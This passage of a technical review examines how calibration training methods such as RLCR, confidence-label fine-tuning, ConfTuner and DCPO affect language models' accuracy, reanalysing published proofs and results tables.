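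The effect on RLCR is again derived mathematically. If all the responses in a group state the same confidence q, the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2q. The standard deviation is also proportional to 2q, so dividing by it cancels that factor. A right answer at 5% confidence is then reinforced exactly as strongly as under a correctness-only reward. If every response states 0%, all the rewards are equal, so there is no difference to rescale.

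The cancellation is only partial when confidence varies within the group. Take one right answer at 10% confidence and three wrong answers at 0%, 10% and 90%:

| Response | RLCR reward | After normalization | Correctness-only reward, after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10% | 0.19 | +0.90 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, 0% | 0 | +0.41 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 10% | −0.01 | +0.38 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.81 | −1.69 | −0.58 |

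Here, the overconfident wrong response lowers the average, so training makes the other two wrong responses more likely. Training on correctness alone would have made all three less likely.

Division can also strengthen the pull towards low confidence. When every response to a hard question is wrong, a correctness reward gives no signal. RLCR still favours the responses with the lowest confidence, and division turns even tiny differences between them into full-sized updates. If this drives the stated confidence to zero, a later right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one.

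The experiments do not suggest that division protects accuracy. Damani and colleagues removed it, so their runs had the full weakening at low confidence, yet RLCR came within a point of correctness-only training on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues also removed it, and RLCR with Qwen2.5 3B stayed within about two points of correctness-only training on every dataset. Xuan and colleagues saw their large losses with GRPO, whose standard form includes the division. The projects differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A good test would repeat one training run with and without the division and track accuracy separately for low-confidence answers.

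### Conflicting gradients

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training itself. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves it fastest. If the inner product of two gradients is negative, a small step that improves one objective makes the other worse. (The proof uses a version of the inner product that measures changes in the model's output probabilities instead of raw changes in the weights.)

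They consider many possible responses to one question. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to the response. Averaging over responses gives the model's accuracy on the question, r, and its average confidence, c. The calibration objective penalizes the difference between c and r. The proposition has two stated premises:

1. The model is overconfident, so c is greater than r.
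2. Right responses tend to have higher confidence, so the covariance Cov(R, φ) is positive.

According to the proof, the inner product is negative under these premises because making right responses more likely also makes confident responses more likely, which raises the average confidence of an already overconfident model. With a squared-error penalty, the inner product equals −2(c − r) Cov(R, φ).

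But making right responses more likely raises accuracy too, and higher accuracy can improve calibration. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 90% confidence in its right responses and 70% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 80%, which is 30 points too high. If training raises its accuracy to 60%, its average confidence rises only to 82%, which is 22 points too high.

The proof misses this because it holds the accuracy target fixed. The appendix defines the calibration objective with a target that depends on the model's weights, but when it computes the gradient, it differentiates only through the confidence. Including the change in the target gives a different inner product for the squared error:

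2(c − r)(Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

This is never negative for an overconfident model. Var(R) is r(1 − r), and Cov(R, φ) is r(1 − r) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance. In the example, the inner product is −0.03 with a fixed target and +0.12 with a moving one. This correction is derived here from the paper's definitions and reverses the proposition's conclusion for the squared error.

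The original formula would correctly describe a training program that treated the accuracy target as a constant. RLCR instead compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome, and making right responses more likely changes the mix of outcomes. A similar calculation for RLCR's squared-error term shows that the gradients agree whenever wrong responses have a larger average squared error than right ones, as is typical of an overconfident model. In the example, the squared errors are 0.49 for wrong responses and 0.01 for right ones.

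The gradients of accuracy and the calibration term do conflict when confidence is low. If right responses have 20% confidence and wrong ones 10%, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.01, so the calibration term penalises the right responses more. The correctness reward of 1 outweighs this difference, but only just over a third of the original incentive remains. So for RLCR, the danger seems to be low confidence, whereas the proposition suggests it is overconfidence.

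The proposition also depends on two other assumptions. First, it equates the inner product with a covariance, which is valid if the model can adjust the probability of each response separately. A network whose responses all depend on the same weights may not be able to do this. The corrected formulas above rely on the same assumption. Second, it assumes that the covariance is positive, which is doubtful for the models that most need calibrating. After correctness-only training, Ma and colleagues' own model had an AUROC of 0.53 for verbalized confidence, barely above chance, so its confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. With a covariance near zero, even the original formula gives almost no conflict.

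Ma and colleagues make the related claim that correctness-only training inevitably causes overconfidence, because the best policy puts all its probability on a single right response. Their proof shows that this policy is one of the best, but a policy that spreads its probability over several right responses earns just as much reward. Full confidence is also justified on a question that the model always gets right. The overconfidence appears when the model is just as sure about new questions that it gets wrong.

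Accuracy and calibration objectives can have the same optimum even where their gradients conflict. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time and always state 90% confidence. Lowering its confidence would improve its calibration now, but if further training could make it right every time, its confidence should eventually rise to 100%. A model that is always right and always certain satisfies both objectives completely. Conflicting gradients can slow training, and a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps may end up with lower accuracy, but such conflicts do not show that a model cannot be both accurate and well calibrated.

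RLCR lost accuracy on several benchmarks in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and training the answer and the confidence with separate signals recovered most of the loss. They also report that RLCR pushed confidence towards extreme values. This fits the low-confidence problem at least as well as it fits the conflict they set out to prove.

### An accuracy threshold

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy conflicts with calibration only above a certain level. The paper studies multiple-choice questions and measures confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters.

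They define the threshold as the highest accuracy among all models with an ECE of exactly zero. They call a model at or below the threshold calibratable, since it could reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy, and a model above it non-calibratable. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 55% accuracy could become perfectly calibrated and keep its accuracy, but one with 70% could not.

That last claim follows from the definition alone. If the best perfectly calibrated model gets 60% right, no model that gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated. The theorems also bound the average difference between a model's probabilities and those of the model at the threshold. For any level of accuracy, some model has a difference of at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the threshold, and no model has a difference below some constant C times that distance. But ECE can be smaller than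 this difference, so the lower bound does not apply to ECE.

Whether any model lies above the threshold depends on which models we include. Xiao and colleagues assume in their bounds that a model can represent any probability distribution over responses. One such model assigns 100% probability to the correct letter for every question. It has perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero, so the threshold is 100% and no model can exceed it.

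A weaker assumption also removes the conflict. As in the ten-answer example, a model that gets 70% right can keep its answers and give each chosen letter a probability of 70%. These probabilities are uninformative, but the ECE of the chosen answers is zero, so the model satisfies the definition. A threshold below 100% therefore has to come from the limits of a particular network and training method. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the threshold for any real architecture, or the constant C.

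### What happened when they trained the models

Xiao and colleagues tested their ideas on four models already trained on human preferences. They pooled questions from MMLU with medical exam and elementary science questions, using 3,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They also tested on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of grade-school science questions.

They trained each model in two ways. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains the model to predict the right answer letter. The regularized version (RCFT) also trains it to predict the text of the question, and adds a penalty when its letter probabilities differ from the observed accuracy of answers with similar confidence. Each cell gives the result before training, after CFT and after RCFT:

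| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (%) | ECE on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu 8B | 62.3 / 64.1 / 83.4 | 0.195 / 0.024 / 0.090 | 78.1 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 0.121 / 0.069 / 0.081 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4 / 44.8 / 60.2 | 0.142 / 0.038 / 0.047 | 52.3 / 61.7 / 60.4 | 0.085 / 0.033 / 0.067 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1 / 66.1 / 85.1 | 0.156 / 0.054 / 0.099 | 66.4 / 70.9 / 71.0 | 0.133 / 0.023 / 0.078 |
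| Mistral 7B | 63.3 / 65.1 / 83.0 | 0.201 / 0.065 / 0.098 | 75.7 / 78.6 / 77.7 | 0.132 / 0.042 / 0.073 |

Accuracy and calibration improved together in every case, including on ARC-Challenge. The training also seems to have preserved what the models had learned from human preferences. GPT-4 chose the CFT model's response over the original's 52% of the time for Llama, 46% for Vicuna, 62% for Olmo and 47% for Mistral.

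However, CFT is a weak test of whether calibration training reduces accuracy, because it has no separate calibration term. Xiao and colleagues tried adding one, found that it made little difference, and left it out. CFT is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on right answers. Its loss, the negative log-probability of the right letter, is a proper score, so it rewards calibrated probabilities as well as right answers. The model also trained on the same kinds of questions as those in the main test, so it could learn both the subject matter and how often it was right about it. The gain on ARC-Challenge is better evidence that the benefit extends beyond the training questions, but ARC-Challenge has the same multiple-choice format and overlaps with them in subject.

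RCFT is more informative about the trade-off. Its models were much more accurate on the main test than the CFT models but less well calibrated. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had crossed the threshold. Another explanation is that training made the models very confident about material from the pooled datasets, and that this confidence extended to test questions they got wrong. Most of the extra accuracy was specific to those datasets. Llama gained 21 points on the main test but only 2 on ARC-Challenge, where its gain with CFT was about the same.

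They also trained with each part of the RCFT loss alone. Without the calibration penalty, calibration was poor but accuracy reached 90%, five to seven points higher than Llama, Olmo and Mistral reached with the penalty. The penalty may therefore have prevented some of the possible gain in accuracy, although accuracy can still end up far higher than it was before training. With only the calibration penalty, ECE was close to zero and accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. This resembles the collapse under calibration-only rewards, but accuracy stops falling at 25% because confidence here comes from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The most likely letter must have a probability of at least 25%, so the model can't give its chosen answer a confidence of zero.

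Label smoothing, a standard technique that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison, trains the model to put slightly less than 100% probability on the right letter and spread the rest over the others. It raised accuracy on the main test by 1 to 6 points but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge for three of the four models, from 78.1% to 71.2% for Llama, from 75.7% to 70.0% for Mistral and from 66.4% to 64.3% for Olmo. Only Vicuna improved. CFT raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge for all four models, so a small change in the training targets can determine whether other abilities suffer.

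## Supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels

Some reinforcement learning rewards are highest when a model gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and reports 0% confidence. Supervised fine-tuning creates no such incentive, because it trains the model to imitate examples and doesn't reward its choice of answer. It can still lower accuracy, because every update changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions.

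After fine-tuning on confidence labels, some models lost 8 or 10 percentage points of accuracy on the trained task, some lost 1 or 2, and some gained accuracy. The experiments differ in several settings at once, so none of them isolates the cause, but the largest losses occurred in experiments that trained the model on the answer as well as the confidence.

### Turning sampled answers into labels

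Nobody knows the true probability that a model will answer a given question correctly, so a developer has to estimate it before training the model to state it. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had GPT-3 answer 100 arithmetic problems of each type and used its accuracy on that type as the confidence label for each problem, which gave about 10,000 training examples. These labels were crude, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low one because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

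What the model learned partly carried over to new kinds of problem. After training on addition and subtraction, it had a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several right answers, compared with 0.341 for always stating the same confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant confidence. The experiment can't show whether training reduced accuracy, because the fine-tuned model stated its confidence in answers that GPT-3 had given before the training.

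Later methods estimate a separate probability for each question, usually in four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each question from the model, with some randomness.
2. Count how many are right.
3. Convert that share into a confidence label.
4. Fine-tune the model on examples that contain the question, a response and the label.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It says Sydney seven times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once, so its success rate is 20%. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) would use 20 as the label. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* uses a scale from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten, and two right answers get a label of 25%. It attaches the label to the most common answer, so the model would learn to write "Sydney" with 25% confidence.

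*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) labels each answer instead of each question. Sydney makes up 70% of the model's answers. If answers with that frequency are right only half the time on other questions, Sydney gets a calibrated probability of 50%, which the paper labels "medium confidence". Canberra, at 20%, would probably get "low" or "very low confidence" even though it is right.

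Ten samples give a rough estimate of how often a model answers a question correctly. If its true success rate on the question is 50%, the label will fall below 30% or above 70% about one time in nine. Hager and colleagues took 100 samples per question from their larger models, which cuts the typical error at that success rate from 16 percentage points to 5.

### Which tokens carry the loss

If the training example is "Sydney, 25%", the usual loss has two parts:

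−ln P(Sydney | question) − ln P(25% | question, Sydney)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the answer "Sydney" and 0.01 to the confidence label "25%" that follows it, its loss on the two is 0.36 + 4.61. Reducing the first term makes the model answer "Sydney" more often and "Canberra" less often, while reducing the second trains it to report low confidence in "Sydney".

A developer can leave out the first part, so that only the confidence tokens carry loss. This does not hold the answers fixed. If L is the confidence loss and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, a step of plain gradient descent changes the log-probability of an answer a by approximately

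−η ∇ln P(a | question) · ∇L

A small training step on the confidence loss leaves the answer loss unchanged only if the gradients of the two losses are orthogonal, which ordinary training does not ensure. The model predicts its confidence from its internal representations of the question and the answer, so training changes how it computes those representations. This may change its answers to similar questions.

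Jang and colleagues describe an optional safeguard that penalizes KL divergence between the trained and original models on the reasoning and answer tokens, but they did not use it in their main runs.

### A loss of accuracy in Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. It got 963 of them right every time and 729 wrong every time, so only 308 had labels between the extremes. The training used rank-16 LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for three epochs. It applied loss to both the answer and the confidence, and used no replay.

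The original plan, registered in advance, was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so as not to teach the model wrong answers. When this failed to improve the model's confidence, the experiment continued with a run on all 2,000 questions. These are the results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions:

| | Original model | Trained on 1,107 questions, right answers only | Trained on all 2,000 questions |
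|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 57.2 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Responses with near-maximum confidence (%) | 97.7 | 98.4 | 49.8 |

The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low confidence labels. When almost every label is 95%, a model can get a low loss by writing 95% for every question, without learning which ones it is likely to get wrong.

With the low labels restored, the model stated 5% confidence on 494 questions and 95% on 498. It got 22.3% of the first group right and 77.1% of the second. It discriminated well but was poorly calibrated, since its confidence was about 17 points too low in the first group and 18 points too high in the second. This was still an improvement on the original model, which was nearly always close to certain and got 57% right.

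Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both runs. Wrong answers can't explain the drop in the filtered run, because its training data had none. The unfiltered run also took nearly twice as many training steps without losing more accuracy. A drop of 7.5 points on 1,000 questions is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, but each run used a single random seed, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw accuracy vary by 7.7 points when they changed only the seed.

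We also do not know whether learning about confidence caused the fall in TriviaQA accuracy. A control model trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement in discrimination depended on informative labels. But the paper does not report that model's accuracy on TriviaQA, so the fall could have come from the informative labels or from fine-tuning in general, perhaps because of the high learning rate or the narrow data.

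### An implausible gain on MMLU

The model trained on all 2,000 questions seemed to improve greatly on MMLU, which was not in its training data. Its accuracy on 498 questions rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, while the model trained on shuffled labels scored 56.1%.

This would put the model ahead of Gemma 3 27B, which scored 74.4% in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense. Their questions and prompts differed, but a small model is unlikely to learn that much about law, medicine and physics from 2,000 trivia questions.

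The models' answer formats probably matter here. The original model wrote "Answer: C", while the trained model wrote a lower-case letter followed by the text of the option, so each format needed its own parser. The parsers could parse all 498 of the original model's responses, 470 of the trained model's, and only 66 from the model trained on shuffled labels, which tended to write long explanations.

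The reported accuracies appear to count only the readable responses. For example, 364 out of 470 is 77.4% and 37 out of 66 is 56.1%, and no whole number out of 498 gives either figure. If unreadable responses counted as wrong, the trained model would score 73.1% and the shuffled one 7.4%. The trained model would still be far ahead of the original, so missing responses do not fully explain its gain. But the shuffled model's 66 readable responses are too few, and too likely to be unusual, to serve as a control. The gain may come from a format that helps the model use its knowledge, an error in the new parser, or a real change in how the model answers. Until someone repeats the test with all three models restricted to answering with a single letter, the gain is weak evidence that confidence training improves other abilities.

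### Training only the confidence

Jang and colleagues put loss only on the confidence, and accuracy rose on every test. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on about 750 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model first wrote its reasoning and answer, and a follow-up prompt then asked how confident it was. They also tested on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and on ARC-Challenge:

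| Test | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama ECE | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (trained task) | 68.7 → 71.3 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 0.193 → 0.055 |
| MATH-500 | 41.2 → 56.6 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 55.0 → 56.4 | 0.379 → 0.259 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.4 → 69.5 | 0.225 → 0.065 | 52.1 → 56.8 | 0.166 → 0.111 |

The trained models reasoned for longer. Llama's average response on GSM8K grew from 227 to 289 tokens, with most of the increase on questions where its confidence was low. About 20% of its responses included some self-checking, up from under 1.5%. The loss did not cover the reasoning, so this change, which happened to help, must have come through the shared weights.

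When Jang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, Llama scored about 69.2% on GSM8K, which is 2.1 points lower than with the real labels but slightly above the original model's 68.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on informative labels, although a two-point difference on about 1,300 questions could easily be chance. Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to chance, but Qwen gained only 1.4 points there. Part of Llama's gain might come from a change particular to that model, such as finishing more of its answers in the required format.

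The order of confidence and reasoning also affected accuracy. When the confidence came first, accuracy fell below the original model's, and it fell sharply without the KL penalty. The confidence is then part of the context from which the model generates its reasoning, so any change in the confidence directly changes the reasoning.

Other experiments with confidence training do not show the same gains. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained models from four families on confidence labels that the models had produced themselves, and compared each with its base model on the same questions. Accuracy stayed close to the base models' while the responses became shorter, the opposite of what happened to Jang and colleagues' Llama. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a model trained only on confidence was far less accurate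 than versions that also learned from correct reasoning and answers. The gap may be due to improvement in those versions rather than a drop in the confidence-only model's accuracy from before training.

### Scoring the confidence directly

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains without sampled labels. It needs one response per question and a check of whether that response is right.

Ordinary training on a label has an odd property. If the label is 70%, the loss depends only on the probability of writing 70%, so a model gets no credit for writing 60% instead of 0%. ConfTuner's loss takes account of the distance. Let sᵢ be the possible confidence levels (0%, 1%, and so on up to 100%), let wᵢ be the probability that the model writes each one, and let y be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

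Σ wᵢ (sᵢ − y)²

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its confidence at random from its own distribution. If the response has a chance p of being right, the expected loss is

Σ wᵢ [(sᵢ − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The model's choice of confidence doesn't affect p(1 − p), so the model does best by putting all its probability on the confidence level closest to p. If p is two thirds, that level is 67%.

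ConfTuner trains on squared error alone, which drove accuracy to zero in reinforcement learning. But it computes the loss on a response that is already fixed, so an update can make the model less confident in that response, but the loss does not reward the model for choosing one that is easier to judge. Any effect on the answers comes only from using the same weights for answers and confidence.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, with learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and two or three epochs. For Llama, they added the ordinary loss on the response text, because it otherwise sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama, from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral. These are the accuracies (%) before and after training:

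| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained task) | 36.2 → 33.2 | 29.0 → 28.6 | 31.6 → 30.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.7 → 78.5 | 86.8 → 86.2 | 69.8 → 70.8 |
| TriviaQA | 74.4 → 72.0 | 55.6 → 55.2 | 62.7 → 60.3 |
| StrategyQA | 71.1 → 66.8 | 70.8 → 67.6 | 67.7 → 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 37.3 → 37.0 | 41.5 → 42.8 | 37.8 → 43.2 |

Li and colleagues call the trained models' accuracy comparable to that of the originals. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but 12 of the 15 are losses, which suggests that training did lower accuracy, by about a point on average. The drop is clearest on StrategyQA, whose questions require the model to work out the necessary reasoning steps itself. All three models lost between 3 and 6 points on it. Ministral, however, gained more than 5 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

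The same comparison includes LACIE, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer responses that are either right and confident or wrong and unconfident. It cut Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 36.2% to 18.5% but barely changed Qwen's. Treating wrong but unconfident responses as good could plausibly teach a model to give more wrong answers, though it is unclear why only some models would learn this.

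### Imitating wrong answers

Hager and colleagues put loss on both the answer and the confidence. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B separately on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each question, the training data included at most one wrong answer alongside the right one. The fairest comparison is with the untrained model under the same prompt:

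| Model and dataset | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 63.7 → 60.1 | 0.587 → 0.693 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 61.3 → 53.2 | 0.548 → 0.743 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 72.1 → 71.2 | 0.539 → 0.632 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 68.5 → 65.3 | 0.545 → 0.784 |

They describe the decrease as small, but Llama lost 8 points on MMLU, as much as Gemma lost. The untrained Llama scored only 51.1% on MMLU when the prompt did not ask for confidence, and the trained model did slightly better than that. But for a user who would have asked for confidence anyway, the training lowers accuracy by 8 points.

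Hager and colleagues tested the effect of the wrong answers by varying their number in experiments with two smaller models on 15 question-answering tasks. The models were Instruct-T5, which had not been trained on these tasks, and FLAN-T5, which had.

| Wrong answers allowed per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-T5 accuracy (%) | 52.9 | 48.6 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| Instruct-T5 AUROC | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
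| FLAN-T5 accuracy (%) | 60.9 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| FLAN-T5 AUROC | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.883 |

Including wrong answers in Instruct-T5's training data improved discrimination but lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Each wrong answer added a training example, so the model also trained for longer, but the obvious explanation for the drop in accuracy is that it learned to imitate the wrong answers. The loss makes every answer in the data more likely, whatever confidence label comes with it.

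This differs from the Gemma experiment, where adding questions with wrong answers didn't affect accuracy. The Gemma model had gotten most of those questions wrong all ten times, so there were few right answers for the training to displace. Hager and colleagues' data included both right and wrong answers to the same question. If a model sometimes answers Canberra and sometimes Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, training it on both answers makes it say Sydney more often than training it on Canberra alone.

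Confidence training improved accuracy for the model that was new to its tasks and reduced it for the two that already performed well on theirs. Instruct-T5 started at 38.7% and improved even with three wrong answers per question, though the wrong answers made the gain smaller. FLAN-T5 started at 65.7% and lost about 4 or 5 points even with no wrong answers. Hager and colleagues had first fine-tuned T5-base on a reading comprehension dataset, and its accuracy on that dataset fell from 81.1% to 71.1% after confidence training with two wrong answers per question.

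### Learning the task and the confidence together

An experiment without confidence labels shows how large the gain can be when a model has much to learn. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) trained two Ministral 3 models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given that reader's earlier reactions. The models trained for one epoch on 57,185 examples from 3,247 readers and were tested on 783 other readers. Confidence was the probability of the token the model chose, "1" for like or "0" for dislike.

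| | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1 → 70.9 | 0.165 → 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6 → 75.8 | 0.200 → 0.006 |

The ordinary loss rewards calibrated probabilities as well as right answers, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments. A single pass over many examples also gives the model little chance to memorize individual outcomes, and memorizing them would make it overconfident.

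But both starting models were less accurate than always predicting a like, which would have been right about 61% of the time. A model that already answers well has less to gain from learning the task. Schwager and colleagues also did not test whether the training harmed other abilities.

The calibration may not extend far beyond the training data either. According to *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of outputs that resemble the training examples, whether or not they are correct. On GSM8K and a reading comprehension dataset, fine-tuned models were slightly more confident about questions more similar to those in the training set. Familiarity correlates with correctness on the trained task, but it may not on a new one.

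### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the trained task, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Tokens with loss | Answers in the training data | Learning rate | Epochs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | Answer and confidence | Model's most common answer | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | −7.6, −7.5 |
| Hager and colleagues, Llama and Ministral | Answer and confidence | Model's own, right and wrong | 3–5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 3 | −0.9 to −8.1 |
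| Li and colleagues | Confidence (and the response for Llama) | Model's own | 1–3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 or 3 | −0.4 to −3.0 |
| Jang and colleagues | Confidence | Model's own | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Up to 2,500 steps | +1.8, +2.7 |
| Schwager and colleagues | Whole sequence, no confidence labels | Readers' real reactions | Library default | 1 | +21.8, +22.2 |

The learning rate is a strong candidate explanation, because the Gemma experiment used a rate 7 to 20 times as high as Li and colleagues did. Cacioli, who also ran the Gemma experiment, compared two rates directly in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026). The training taught Llama 3 8B to assign higher probabilities to its correct answers on TriviaQA. At a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy fell from 67.6% by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points across three runs with different training questions. At half that rate, accuracy stayed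 at 67.6%.

The lower learning rate also changed confidence less. On science questions, the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong answers doubled from 0.076 to 0.152 at the higher rate, but rose only to 0.091 at the lower one. A developer may therefore be able to avoid the loss of accuracy by training less, but confidence would also change less. Hager and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their models lost more accuracy on MMLU, where they trained for three epochs at rates of 4 or 5 × 10⁻⁵, than on SocialIQA, where they trained for one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The datasets differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

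Training on the answer as well as the confidence probably lowers accuracy further. In the table's experiments that trained only the confidence, accuracy on the trained task never fell by more than about a point. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Llama was the only model also trained on the response, which was meant to keep it close to its original behaviour. Its accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average across the five tests, against about 0.6 for each of the other models. One model is weak evidence, and Llama may simply lose accuracy more easily than the others.

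The effect on accuracy could also depend on the kind of question. On a mathematics problem, a model that has become less confident can check its working and correct a mistake, as Jang and colleagues' Llama did. On a trivia question with a one-line answer, the model either recalls the fact or doesn't, so lower confidence won't help. This would explain why confidence training raised accuracy on GSM8K but not on TriviaQA, where Li and colleagues' three models all lost a little accuracy even with a low learning rate.

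## Reinforcement learning with confidence rewards

In reinforcement learning, the reward can include correctness, so a model can learn to answer better while it learns to state its confidence. Accuracy on the trained task usually ends well above its starting level. It is therefore more useful to compare the model with one trained by RLVR, which rewards only correctness, and measure how much of RLVR's accuracy gain is lost when a confidence reward is added.

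### One training step

The experiments below use GRPO or variants of it. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, each with reasoning, an answer and usually a stated confidence. A program scores the answers and confidences, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The updated model then writes the next group, so it learns from its own current responses, which are called on-policy data.

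RLCR subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the correctness reward and applies the result to every token in the response. This can discourage good reasoning. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, three times with 90% confidence and once with 30%. The 90% responses each earn 0.99 and the 30% response earns 0.51, for an average of 0.87. Because the 30% response scores below average, the update makes it less likely, including the reasoning that led to its correct answer. RLVR would not make any of the four responses more or less likely, because they would all earn the same reward.

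The model also learns only about the confidence values it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses before training, and proved that updates are smaller for values a model is less likely to write. After RLCR training, the three most common values still appeared in about two thirds of one model's responses to mathematics questions. CalibSFT, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, is meant to widen the range of values the model writes.

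### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model without instruction tuning, on two kinds of question. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. They had removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell gives the result for the starting model, RLVR and RLCR:

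| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7 / 63.0 / 62.1 | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3 / 53.9 / 56.2 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1 / 72.9 / 72.7 | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8 / 52.5 / 50.9 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 |

On the trained tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point and greatly improved calibration. It also improved discrimination, with an AUROC on HotpotQA of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for RLVR, so the model did not achieve its low ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time.

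Out-of-domain accuracy moved in opposite directions. RLCR was 2.3 points ahead of RLVR after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points behind after training on mathematics, but above the starting model both times. (A version with a supervised warm-up did much worse out of domain.)

RLCR's prompt also tells the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and this instruction might have helped it answer. Damani and colleagues therefore tested the HotpotQA models with and without it. Without the instruction, the RLCR model's average response length on HotpotQA fell from 249 tokens to 113, but its accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% on HotpotQA and 56.5% out of domain. Adding the instruction to the RLVR model lowered its out-of-domain accuracy from 53.9% to 52.6%. RLCR's out-of-domain advantage therefore seems to come from the training rather than the prompt.

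Developers may also be able to recover the lost point of accuracy by sampling several responses per question. Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model was more accurate when they weighted each response's vote by its confidence than when they used an ordinary majority vote.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues designed Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) to keep the confidence reward from affecting the reasoning. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get a reward for correctness only, and the confidence tokens get a reward for calibration only. The algorithm normalizes the two rewards separately within the group and uses a mask to apply each to its own tokens. In the example with four right answers, DCPO would change only the confidence.

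The target for the confidence combines two quantities:

target = λ × (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this response is right, 0 if it is wrong)

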